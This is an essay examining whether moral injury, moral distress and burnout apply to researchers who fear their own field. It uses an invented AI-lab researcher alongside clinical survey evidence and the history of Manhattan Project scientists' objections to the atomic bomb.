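# Moral injury and burnout among researchers who believe their field is dangerous

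## What are moral injury and burnout, and can a harm that has not happened cause them?

Moral injury is lasting distress, such as guilt, shame, anger or lost trust, after a person does, fails to prevent or witnesses something that violates their deep moral beliefs, or is betrayed into it. Clinicians developed the idea while working with combat veterans. Burnout is a response to chronic stress at work, with exhaustion, detachment or cynicism, and a sense of being less effective. Most research on it has been in human services, particularly health care, according to *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016).

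Both ideas are also relevant to a less familiar group, researchers who believe their own field is dangerous. Some of the physicists who built nuclear weapons believed this, and so do some of the people building advanced AI systems today. Climate scientists are in a similar position, except that they study a danger without creating it. The idea of moral injury does not quite fit the people building AI because, unlike a veteran who remembers something that happened, they are troubled by something that has not happened and may never happen.

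The following case is invented and combines situations that such a researcher could face. Mara trains models at a frontier AI lab, one of the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI systems. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that this technology will kill a very large number of people. She joined because the lab's leaders had promised in writing to hold back any model that failed certain safety tests. In March a model failed two of them. Mara asked for six more weeks, her manager refused, and the leaders rewrote the promise so that the launch could go ahead. Mara wrote part of the release notes, which did not mention the tests. Nobody has died. Mara still goes to work every morning, but she now sleeps badly and no longer talks to friends about her job.

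### Two accounts of moral injury

Jonathan Shay, the psychiatrist who introduced the term "moral injury" in the 1990s, spent twenty years treating Vietnam veterans at a clinic in Boston. His definition in *Moral Injury* (2014) requires that someone betrays "what's right", that this person holds legitimate authority, and that the stakes are high. He drew it from his patients' stories and from the *Iliad*, where the commander Agamemnon publicly seizes the captive woman whom Achilles holds as his prize of honour. Shay thought the seizure mattered beyond the two men because people who live under someone's power constantly watch whether that person deserves trust. He described the damage as mainly a loss of trust. Veterans come to expect harm, exploitation and humiliation from everyone, and they respond by striking first, withdrawing or deceiving.

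A second account gives more weight to the person's own conduct. *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) starts from "potentially" morally injurious experiences: perpetrating, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs. Researchers now usually use the term "potentially morally injurious event" for an act, omission or betrayal that could cause moral injury, but such events usually do not cause it. In *The role of measurement in moral injury care* (Griffin, Warner and colleagues, 2026), the participants were veterans, health workers and first responders who had all been through such an event, and about three quarters of them reported minimal symptoms.

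Shay thought the two accounts differed mainly in who commits the violation, a powerholder in his account and the self in the other. This slightly oversimplifies the difference, since Litz and colleagues also counted wrongs that a person only sees or hears about. But he was right that both kinds of violation can occur together. His example is a Marine who obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind. Something similar happened to Mara on a smaller scale in March, when her leaders broke a promise and she helped with the launch.

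Litz and colleagues also proposed a sequence by which an event becomes an injury. It begins with an act that sharply contradicts what the person expected of themselves or others. The person has to notice the contradiction, at the time or later, and noticing it produces dissonance, an inner conflict between what happened and what they believe to be right. They then look for an explanation, and whether the event becomes an injury depends largely on which one they accept. A soldier who sees a death at a checkpoint as a single event, caused by the extraordinary pressure of war, can go on believing in their own decency. The soldier may instead decide that the act came from a permanent flaw in their character that shows in everything they do.

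The feelings that follow differ too. Guilt is about the act and often moves people to make amends, while shame is about the whole self and makes people want to hide. In the model, hiding leads to more hiding because it cuts the person off from peers, family, leaders or clergy who might have heard the story and accepted them anyway. With nobody to disagree, the person goes on condemning themselves. Painful memories intrude, each giving them another reason to avoid company, and over time they become more certain that they are beyond forgiveness. Litz and colleagues called this model preliminary. They assembled it from earlier work on atrocities, killing, guilt and trauma, before anyone had studied moral injury systematically.

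Mara's case fits parts of the sequence well and one part badly. The soldier's best defence is that the war was responsible and has ended, which is hard to use for someone who still has the job. Mara can blame the launch deadline, a specific outside pressure, but she cannot tell herself that the episode is over, because she will work on another release in the autumn.

### Moral distress, burnout, trauma and fear

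Moral distress is an older term than moral injury and comes from nursing. Andrew Jameton used it in 1984 for the strain on nurses who knew what they ought to do but whose institution made it nearly impossible. VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025), in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, break his definition into two parts, a moral judgment and an inability to act on it. Jameton deliberately left out dilemmas, where a person cannot tell what is right, because he thought that talking about them softened the criticism hospitals deserved. Mara's moral distress comes from the refusal of the six weeks, since she had made up her mind and the institution stood in the way.

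Later writers broadened "moral distress" to cover dilemmas and other troubling situations. VanderWeele and colleagues go further and treat moral injury as moral distress that persists. Their scheme explains how distress can become injury, but it blurs the institution's role, which Jameton cared about. Jameton's narrower sense is more useful for someone in Mara's position because it separates what she did from what her employer stopped her from doing.

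Burnout need not have any moral content. Mara could burn out with the same hours and the same manager even if her lab sold hotel-booking software. *Job Burnout* (Maslach, Schaufeli and Leiter, 2001) describes burnout as a prolonged response to chronic emotional and interpersonal stressors at work, with the three dimensions of exhaustion, cynicism and inefficacy. The World Health Organization uses nearly the same three in its International Classification of Diseases. The WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) attributes the syndrome to workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, restricts the term to working life, and lists it among the reasons other than illness that people contact health services. Researchers still disagree about what burnout is and how it develops, according to *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* (2026).

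Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) overlaps with moral injury but is distinct from it. VanderWeele and colleagues note that a diagnosis of PTSD requires a person to keep re-experiencing the trauma and to avoid reminders of it, while someone with a moral injury may do neither. Fear is a major component of PTSD but may play little part in moral injury. Moral injury always involves a judgment about right and wrong, but PTSD may not, since an event such as an earthquake can cause it.

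Litz and colleagues cited evidence that even in war, danger does not explain all psychological harm. Vietnam veterans who had killed but had seen only light combat had more PTSD symptoms than veterans who had seen heavy combat and had not killed. But the effect of killing showed up as symptoms of PTSD, the condition from which moral injury is supposed to differ. Litz and colleagues also reported that physical arousal, the jumpiness of someone who has been in mortal danger, was not part of moral injury. But Shay had seen plenty of it in veterans whose leaders had betrayed them, and he thought that the body reacts to such a betrayal as it does to an attack.

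Mara has not been in mortal danger, but she is afraid. Her sister, a dentist, has read the same forecasts, also believes in the one chance in ten, and also lies awake. The sister has broken no rule of her own, no employer has overruled her conscience, and her work does not exhaust her, so her distress is plain fear. Mara has that fear too, mixed with other things.

These states can contribute to one another. VanderWeele and colleagues regard moral distress as a possible precursor of moral injury, and *Healthcare Workers and COVID-19-Related Moral Injury* links moral distress in health care with burnout and the intention to leave. A person can therefore have several at once, and a complaint such as "I can't do this any more" is not enough to tell which.

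### The 2025 change to the psychiatric manual

Clinicians in the United States classify mental disorders with the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM). In September 2025 the association widened the manual's category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" and renamed it "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The new text, quoted in *Defining Moral Injury* (Smith, 2026), covers experiences that disrupt a person's understanding of right and wrong, or their sense that they themselves, other people or institutions are good. Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues, who worked on the proposal, write in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* (2025) that a moral problem in this sense may be a dilemma, moral distress or moral injury.

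The category is a Z code, which lets a clinician record a problem that may need attention, such as bereavement or trouble at work, without saying that the patient is ill. Smith stresses that the new category is not a diagnosis in itself. The Human Flourishing Program, the Harvard research group that led the campaign for the change, described it as a way to give moral struggles clinical attention without treating them as pathology. A headline from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health made a stronger claim, calling moral injury an officially recognised "mental health condition".

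There was similar confusion about burnout in 2019. According to Medical Xpress' *'Burn-out' is an 'occupational phenomenon' not disease* (2019), the WHO announced that it had listed burnout in its classification for the first time, although the previous edition had already included it. A day later, the WHO had to explain that it did not consider burnout a medical condition.

VanderWeele and colleagues have suggested a "moral injury disorder" for people whose persistent moral distress badly impairs their lives, beyond what their culture or religion would lead one to expect. They say it would need considerable further research, and the 2025 update did not create it. Some researchers think even the Z code carries a risk. *Moral orienting systems* (2026) warns that a diagnostic frame can lead people to treat an organisation's failure as one person's problem. For Mara, the practical effect is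 modest. A therapist could now record that she has a moral problem, whether or not she also had depression or any other disorder.

### The missing event

The new wording leaves open whether the troubling experience has to be a wrong already done, but the older definitions are stricter. Litz and colleagues wrote that moral injury "requires an act of transgression". Current measurement follows the older definitions. In the questionnaire that Griffin and colleagues used, people describe a specific event and report their distress about it, so that ordinary unhappiness does not count as moral injury. Two of the researchers read the descriptions and rejected 279 of them as too vague or as not describing such an event, including "I wish I knew the things I now know". If Mara wrote "I work on something that might kill people one day", her description could easily be rejected too.

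Her state could instead be called anticipatory distress, meaning fear, grief or guilt about a harm that has not yet happened. Which name is right depends on whether the wrong lies in the work she is doing now or in the harm it may cause later.

Someone who thinks moral injury can apply to Mara can argue that she is already acting wrongly, even though the catastrophe is still in the future. Most people accept some rule against exposing strangers to a grave risk without asking them. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still broken that rule, and if Mara honestly believes her estimate, she may be breaking it every working day. On this view, the transgression has already happened, even though no one knows yet how much damage it will do.

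The argument from betrayal is simpler. Shay's definition requires a trusted authority, high stakes and a violation of what is right, but it doesn't require anyone to die. Rewriting the promise arguably meets all three conditions, and it happened on a specific date. If Mara wrote on the questionnaire that her leaders had promised to hold back a dangerous model and then released it, and that she had helped, she would be describing a betrayal and an act of her own that had already happened.

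Many specialists would also accept a moral injury that has no single decisive event behind it. Smith, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care*, held six focus groups with 33 researchers, clinicians and spiritual-care practitioners. Some, mostly from military settings, wanted to reserve the term for one high-stakes event that could cause serious injury or death. The majority thought this too narrow, and one participant described high stakes that build up "drip, drip, drip". VanderWeele and colleagues do not require a transgression. Under their definition, an experience qualifies if it persistently "disrupts or threatens" a person's sense of their own goodness or their beliefs about right and wrong. They include people who see no morally acceptable way forward, and Mara may well be one of them if she believes that leaving would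 only hand her work to someone less careful.

But a definition that covers Mara so easily may cover too many people. Smith passes on a warning from the anthropologist Tine Molendijk about "concept creep", in which enthusiasts stretch a term until it reflects their own moral beliefs more than the people they apply it to. That is a risk here, because saying that AI researchers suffer moral injury comes close to saying that AI research is wrong, which is in dispute. Smith would ask what has been violated, and whether the person did something wrong or is distressed by a situation beyond their control. Someone who thinks Mara's one-in-ten figure is wildly exaggerated will see a frightened person, but no transgression apart from the broken promise.

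Another objection is that Mara has had months to decide, while *Healthcare Workers and COVID-19-Related Moral Injury* describes injurious events as rare, abnormally stressful situations with little time to decide. The experts in the focus groups also often traced moral injury to acts that nobody can undo, but Mara can still partly correct hers by resigning, objecting or working on the safety tests. Guilt that pushes her to do one of these things is working as it should, and calling it an injury could suggest that the aim is to get rid of it. Self-forgiveness, which Litz and colleagues treat as part of recovery, makes sense for the release notes but little sense for a disaster that has not occurred.

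The objections are strong against the idea that a forecast alone can cause moral injury, but weak against the idea that what people do while believing the forecast can cause it. The classic accounts already allow for the latter. Litz and colleagues accepted that people may recognise a transgression long after the act, so a physicist who had worked contentedly on the atomic bomb until August 1945 could be injured by that work in September. Someone like Mara may be troubled partly because she already imagines herself looking back.

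Burnout is easier to explain than moral injury when the harm has not happened. It requires chronic stress at work, and daily dread of what the work might lead to is a present stress even if the feared harm never happens.

A thought experiment can help distinguish moral injury from fear in a particular person. Suppose Mara learned, on evidence she fully trusted, that AI could never cause a catastrophe. Her fear would end, and so would her sister's distress. If she was still angry about the promise, and still ashamed of what she had left out of the notes while she believed the danger was real, that anger and shame would be the best candidates for moral injury. The test is imperfect because people tend to forgive themselves for a gamble that turns out well, and relief could remove guilt that was real the day before. It also requires information that a general questionnaire about worry cannot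 supply. The two sisters could give identical answers about how often they lie awake thinking about AI, even though only Mara has anything to forgive herself for.

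## How strong is the evidence on moral injury at work?

Most claims about how common moral injury is at work come from questionnaires that ask soldiers, nurses, teachers and police officers about wrongs done on the job. A person can sleep badly and still agree with few of the statements on such a questionnaire.

Brennan, Roberts and Cole (2024), in *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, pooled 88 studies, 78 of which measured moral injury. (The others measured embitterment disorder, a proposed condition in which an unjust event leaves a person bitter, helpless and hostile.) Across occupations, 67% of people reported at least one potentially morally injurious event. 48% had witnessed wrongdoing by others, 46% had felt betrayed, and 31% said they had crossed a moral line themselves. For symptoms, rather than events, the review gives a pooled percentage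 only for health professionals, 45% of whom had what the studies counted as clinically relevant moral injury.

More civilians than soldiers reported betrayal, with rates of 33% in the armed forces, 58% among health workers and 68% among educators. For wrongdoing by others, the rates were 31%, 55% and 80% respectively, although the last comes from a single study. This is surprising because the idea of moral injury began with combat veterans, and Brennan and colleagues suggest that military training may protect people. But many of the health studies date from the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospital work was unusually bad, and soldiers and nurses may also expect different things of their leaders. The result still matters for someone like Mara because it suggests that large numbers of people can feel betrayed at work, even in jobs unconnected to war.

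The review has serious weaknesses, most of which Brennan and colleagues point out. Results varied so much between studies that chance could explain only about 2% of the variation in most of the pooled results, so the 67% average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Only ten of the 88 studies had a low risk of bias. In the better studies, 47% of participants reported an event, compared with 72% in the weaker ones. In 77 of the studies, researchers questioned people only once, so they could not tell what came first. None of the occupations was research science. Brennan and colleagues also note that the review mostly covered frontline public services, and that other civilian jobs may carry less risk.

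### What a score means

The most common questionnaire in the review was the Moral Injury Events Scale, which asks people to rate nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). One statement, quoted in *Negative Posttrauma Cognitions Mediate the Association Between Morally Injurious Events*, is "I feel betrayed by leaders who I once trusted". Some researchers count a 4 ("slightly agree") as exposure to betrayal, while others require a 5 or a 6, so the percentage of people counted as exposed depends on the cutoff each study uses.

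No cut-off score for moral injury is well established. *Associations between higher exposure to potentially morally injurious events* reports that the scale has no suggested clinical threshold. *Impact and Risk of Moral Injury Among Deployed Veterans* defined "high" moral injury as the top quarter of scores, a rule that will label roughly 25% of any group as high, whatever its members have experienced.

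Brennan and colleagues tested whether studies with different cut-offs gave different results for moral injury and found no significant difference, but a real difference would be hard to detect among studies this varied. The effect of the cut-off is much easier to see in their figures for embitterment, where they pooled results from one scale at three cut-offs. The lowest gave 37%, the middle 26% and the highest 11%.

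The 45% figure for health professionals is similarly fragile because it depends on a cutoff close to the average score. It comes from a symptom scale with ten items, each scored from 1 to 10, and researchers usually count a total above 36 as clinically relevant. The average across the studies was about 37, so moving the cutoff a few points either way could reclassify many people.

A second problem with the Moral Injury Events Scale is that it combines what happened with how people feel about it. It includes both "I saw things that were morally wrong" and "I am troubled by having witnessed others' immoral acts". A soldier who saw atrocities and feels nothing about them could answer 6 and 1, which gives the same total as the 4 and 3 of a clerk who saw some doubtful expense claims and is hardly bothered. In *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel*, anyone who strongly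 disagreed with certain statements automatically received the same answer on a later one. This keeps the answers consistent, but it ties the two kinds of question together even more closely.

The mixture also makes it hard to study consequences. If people with high scores are more depressed, the event may have harmed them, or depressed people may be more troubled by things in general. Part of the correlation is built into the scale, because some of the statements measure distress.

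Newer scales separate events from symptoms. As late as 2022, *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* described moral injury as a "putative syndrome" with no operational definition and no standard measure. The project behind that paper produced the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, which has 14 symptom items and a maximum score of 56. Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off score for it. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a paper on Swedish veterans, mentions a threshold of 37 from an Australian sample and advises caution in using it elsewhere. McNally (2026), in *Moral injury in animal care workers*, used a threshold of 31, which other researchers had derived from the scores of US veterans. Someone who scored 34 would have a moral injury by the US threshold but not by the Australian one.

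Different instruments can produce very different estimates of moral injury in the same profession. For *A mixed-methods analysis of moral injury among healthcare workers* (2024), Scoglio, Stelson and colleagues surveyed 14,516 health workers, nearly all women, in the first months of the pandemic. They used one reworded statement from the Moral Injury Events Scale, about being troubled by one's own acts or failures to act, and 9.9% agreed. A national US survey in 2021 used a symptom scale and found probable moral injury in 7.3% of health workers. Both surveys took place during the pandemic, so calmer conditions can't explain why their figures are so far below 45%.

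### Suicidal thoughts and the overlap with depression

That national survey is also some of the best evidence that moral injury matters to people's health. For *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, Griffin, Maguen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 401 combat veterans, 431 health workers and 400 first responders from a panel designed to represent US households, instead of recruiting volunteers. Participants completed the Moral Injury and Distress Scale, which has 18 statements about the past month, such as "I think about how I should have been able to do more". Each statement is scored from 0 to 4, and a total of 27 or more counts as probable moral injury.

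About 6% of the sample reached that score. Of these, 65.8% had had suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, compared with 8.8% of everyone else, and 40.5% had ever attempted suicide, compared with 5.4% of the others. Depression or PTSD might account for these gaps, so the researchers adjusted for probable cases of both, along with age, gender, race and ethnicity, and occupation. The odds of recent suicidal thoughts were still 3.38 times as high among people with probable moral injury (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 6.96), and the odds of a past attempt were 6.20 times as high (2.87 to 13.40).

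The intervals are wide because 6% of 1,232 people is only about 74. The result for attempts is also harder to interpret than the result for thoughts, because the attempt could have happened at any age, while the questions about moral injury, depression and PTSD covered only recent weeks. If a veteran attempted suicide during a severe depression at 20 and has no depression at 50, adjusting for present symptoms would miss the cause. The researchers say that people with a past attempt may be more likely to develop a moral injury later.

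In their 2026 study of symptom profiles, Griffin and colleagues took the 645 people in the same survey who had described a valid event and used a statistical method to group them by their pattern of answers. Three quarters had minimal symptoms, 20.2% had moderate symptoms and 5.1% had severe symptoms. People in the moderate group mostly felt guilty and thought they should have done more. Those in the severe group felt this too, but they had also withdrawn from others, felt helpless and avoided seeking support because they thought nobody would understand. This resembles the cycle of shame and hiding that Litz and colleagues proposed in 2009, although a single survey cannot show that one stage led to the next.

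The severe group is also the best evidence for critics who think moral injury is largely a new name for familiar conditions, since 84.8% of the group screened positive for PTSD and 75.8% for depression. McNally found that scores for shame, one half of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, correlated with depression at 0.65, so the two shared about two fifths of their variation. Moral injury plausibly overlaps with burnout too, because a nurse who has become cynical about her hospital and feels that she is failing her patients might score highly on questionnaires for both. Thibodeau, Nash and colleagues (2023), in *The Association of Moral Injury and Healthcare Clinicians' Wellbeing*, reviewed 18 articles on health workers and found that moral injury was associated with both burnout and poor mental health.

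Defenders of the concept reply that it predicts things the other conditions do not. Griffin and colleagues point out that 9.1% of the severe group scored within normal limits for both depression and PTSD, so ordinary screening would have missed them. That is a reasonable clinical argument, but it rests on three people in a group of 33.

The adjusted result for suicidal thoughts is stronger, but the adjustment was incomplete. The model treated depression as either present or absent. People in the severe group averaged about 15 on a depression scale where 10 counts as a probable case, so many of them were well above that cutoff. Among people who count as depressed, those with a moral injury may be the most depressed, and a yes-or-no adjustment would not fully account for that difference. The researchers also did not adjust for burnout. There is therefore fair evidence that a moral injury score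 adds something to standard screening for depression and PTSD, but this survey cannot show whether it adds anything to a burnout score.

Overlapping symptoms would not make the concept useless. Bereavement and redundancy can both lead to depression, and a doctor would still want to know which had happened. But critics have some reason to object to treating a high score as proof of the cause. Clinicians have a standard interview for judging the severity of PTSD but, as Griffin and colleagues acknowledge, not of moral injury, so they have to rely on what people report about themselves.

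### Leaving the job and making mistakes

Employers may care more about whether distressed people leave or make mistakes. The most useful evidence on leaving comes from Scoglio and colleagues, because they surveyed the same people again about a year later. By then, 42.2% of those who had first reported moral injury had quit or seriously considered quitting, compared with 21.0% of the rest. The reports of moral injury came before the answers about quitting, but the comparison does not adjust for working conditions, and bad conditions could cause both. Studies that follow people over time are still rare. Thibodeau and colleagues found only two among the articles they reviewed.

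Burnout has a much larger literature than moral injury, especially in medicine. Hodkinson, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Associations of physician burnout with career engagement and quality of patient care*, pooled 170 studies of 239,246 physicians. Among physicians with burnout, the odds of wanting to leave were 3.10 times as high, and the odds of regretting their choice of career 3.49 times as high, as among those without. The difference in probability is smaller than these ratios suggest. If 20% of physicians without burnout wanted to leave, an odds ratio of 3.10 would imply that about 44% of those with burnout did, roughly twice the share.

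People who want to leave also don't always do so. In *Associations between burnout and career disengagement factors among general practitioners*, a third of 351 family doctors in England expressed a moderate or high intention to quit patient care within five years, but many of them could change their minds in that time.

Hodkinson and colleagues also found that the odds of patient safety incidents were about twice as high among physicians with burnout (2.04). For both leaving and safety, however, the range they expected for a new study's result included 1, meaning no difference. There were signs of publication bias, and 150 of the 170 studies were cross-sectional. In most of the safety studies, the physicians reported the incidents themselves. Because burnout is partly defined by feeling ineffective, physicians with burnout may report more errors without making more.

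The few comparisons with hospital records suggest that relying on self-reports can affect the results. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care*, a review of earlier reviews, found several that linked burnout to more safety incidents. But two of those reviews found the link only for errors that staff perceived, not for errors that auditors found in patients' charts.

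A newer meta-analysis of 85 studies with more than 288,000 nurses found that burnout was associated with more infections, falls and medication errors, according to *Nurse burnout tied to lower patient safety, study finds*, a summary from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. Burnout was also associated with a poorer safety climate, a measure of how safe staff think their workplace is. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations, according to Firth's *Nurse Burnout*. This last result has the same weakness as self-reported errors, because a worn-out nurse may take a darker view of the ward.

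In *Burnout and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2026) examined eight reviews and the studies they covered. Only a minority of those studies (two of 20 in one review) used formally recorded outcomes such as deaths, infections or complications, and their results were inconsistent. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet justify calling burnout a direct predictor of harm to patients. They did not search the literature exhaustively, and they accept that official records are also flawed, since staff have to notice an error and be willing to report it. They add that the distress of making a serious mistake could cause burnout, or that a badly run hospital could produce both exhausted staff and unsafe care.

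The evidence linking burnout to leaving is therefore better than the evidence linking it to errors. Burnt-out doctors are probably more likely to think about leaving, though how much more likely will vary a great deal. It is still uncertain whether burnout itself makes them more dangerous to patients.

### From hospitals to laboratories

Some of these findings probably apply to researchers. Most people who go through a potentially morally injurious event do not develop severe symptoms, and there is no obvious reason why scientists would be different. The link between burnout and wanting to leave is also likely to hold outside medicine, although the odds ratio for physicians is a poor guide to its strength among researchers.

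In McNally's survey of 291 animal care workers, 31.8% of those who had taken part in a wrong met the threshold for moral injury, compared with 12.0% of those who had only witnessed a wrong or been affected by one. This finding is useful as a hypothesis about AI labs. If it holds there, Mara would be at more risk from having written the release notes than from having heard about the failed tests. However, McNally recruited through social media and professional networks, so people who felt strongly about the subject may have been more willing to answer.

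Scoglio and colleagues found that health workers who reported more conflict in their roles were more likely to report moral injury, even after adjusting for workplace, contact with COVID-19 patients and protective equipment. One of their questions, about having to bend a rule or policy to get the work done, would make sense to Mara without any rewording.

The percentages from other occupations should not be applied directly to researchers. In the 2026 study, the odds of moderate or severe symptoms were about half as high for people with a master's degree or higher as for people with an associate's degree or less. Since researchers tend to have advanced degrees, rates from hospitals and fire stations could overstate their risk. But the national survey's scoring could understate it, because anyone whose description of an event was rejected as too vague got a symptom score of zero, however distressed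 they were. The same person could still count as exposed on the Moral Injury Events Scale, which doesn't ask for a description.

The findings on errors are the hardest to apply to AI safety work. An auditor can look for a wrong dose in a patient's chart and recognise it as a mistake. If a tired researcher overlooks a dangerous ability while testing an AI model, nobody may notice for months, and there may be no agreed record to check. The findings are uncertain even in hospitals, where researchers can count infections and deaths, so they are a weak basis for predicting how burnout would affect a safety team.

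Of the people in these surveys, the closest to laboratory workers were five of McNally's participants, who worked with research animals. But her survey is still relevant to people who fear a future harm. Unlike most researchers who use the scale, she gave the symptom questions to everyone, including people who said that no morally injurious event had happened to them, and a few of those people scored above the threshold. McNally had suspected that people in morally difficult workplaces might be affected without being able to name an event. That could explain these scores, but these people may equally have been depressed for some other reason, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

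## What happened to the physicists who built nuclear weapons?

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs left testimony in a few documents from 1945 and in many more memoirs and interviews from later decades. Nobody surveyed them about guilt or exhaustion, so we can't determine from this testimony how common distress was. But it comes from people who had believed in advance that their work could lead to a catastrophe, and some of them went on describing their feelings about it for forty years.

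The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons worked on the Manhattan Project, a secret US Army programme run by General Leslie Groves. With British and Canadian help, it made the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did much of the early research on reactors and plutonium, the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had a pilot plant for producing plutonium, and staff at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs.

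### Why they joined and why they stayed

Many of the physicists joined because they feared a German bomb. Seven Chicago scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, described this fear in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), while the war with Japan was still going on. They wrote that American scientists had pushed for the project mainly because they knew German scientists were working on such a weapon and thought Hitler's government would not hesitate to use it. The scientists had worried until the last day of the war in Europe about what Germany might achieve.

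Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, realised in 1939 that a bomb might be possible. His first reflex, he recalled in 1985, was "to put the whole thing out of my mind" (quoted in The Independent). He could not, because he kept fearing that someone else would build it. He eventually joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb of his own. Someone like Mara could similarly see the danger of her field as a reason to stay at her lab.

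Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", part of which is available as *Rotblat Account*, describes how he lost his reason for working on the bomb. In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the house in Los Alamos where Rotblat was staying and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt "the sense of betrayal of an ally". He was already unhappy about the work, according to an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Near the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project, and he asked to go home.

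This resembles what Shay meant by a betrayal of "what's right", since Groves held legitimate authority and the stakes were very high. It differs in that Groves revealed that he and Rotblat had never been working toward the same goal, rather than breaking a promise to him.

When Joseph Rotblat decided to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented conversations, but he had also broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum's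 *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

In 1944, Rotblat gave his colleagues the cover story that he was leaving for his family, so we know his real motive largely from what he said later.

Rotblat asked other scientists, before and long after he left the Manhattan Project, why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious and wanted to see whether the calculations would come true. They thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists "were not bothered by moral scruples". This was only his impression, and he may have judged those who stayed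 harshly because he had chosen to leave.

Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, gave an explanation that is not on Rotblat's list. Byers (2002) reports in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that Feynman told the BBC shortly before his death that, in the race against the clock, he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. On this account, he never reconsidered whether to stay. Byers also reports that in March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb, and Groves replied that he had heard no rumours of it. Work on the bomb continued after Germany surrendered on 8 May.

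### The objections of 1945

The scientists in Chicago had more time to think because, as Byers points out, they had largely solved their main technical problems while Los Alamos was still rushing to finish. Some of the younger ones organised seminars on what nuclear energy would mean for society, despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes. The contrast suggests that a slower pace of work makes objections more likely, but the two laboratories also had different leaders and different jobs. The theorists had already concluded that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so the arguments in Chicago were about what governments would do with it.

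Franck and colleagues argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust the United States needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. They proposed showing the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. They expected that, without an agreement, other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

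They also wrote that everyone who knew the facts lived "with the vision before our eyes of sudden destruction", like the attack on Pearl Harbor but a thousand times worse and in every major American city. This clearly describes anticipatory distress, and they wrote it before anyone had exploded a nuclear weapon. But the document was meant to alarm officials, so the passage is weaker evidence of how they felt.

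The Franck Report is less of a moral protest than its reputation suggests. Kirstein (2001) argues in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* that it recommended a demonstration for tactical rather than ethical reasons. Franck and his colleagues accepted that, after a demonstration, the United States might use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum.

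Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report to Washington with a note arguing against it, warning that delay would lengthen the war and lead to more deaths. Four days later he and three other senior physicists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, advised the government on the same question. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), they replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

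Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then circulated a petition in early July 1945 asking the president not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He had helped to start the work he was objecting to, having thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the letter from Albert Einstein that alerted President Roosevelt in 1939. The petition gained 59 signatures in Chicago, according to the note printed with *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. In a cover letter of July 4, 1945, he reminded colleagues that people were condemning ordinary Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and told them that scientists who kept quiet about the bomb would have less excuse.

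Szilard then softened the text to win more support. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he asked that the country not use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. Seventy people signed this version, from junior chemists to division directors. They warned that a failure of restraint would weaken America's moral position before the world "and in our own eyes". Those last words come close to describing the inner conflict that begins moral injury in Litz and colleagues' model.

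Others at Oak Ridge signed related petitions. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, one of the signers, counts about 152 signatures across three documents. But two Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition in which they accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and claimed to speak for colleagues with sons and daughters at the front. Parker told Compton that no political or moral issue should delay the bomb's use, a view that others on the project almost certainly shared.

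Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Groves kept it for about a week before sending it to the Secretary of War's office on 1 August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither the Secretary nor President Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum. Gest reports that the army kept it classified until 1958. When Szilard asked why, an officer suggested that readers might conclude, correctly, there had been dissension on the project.

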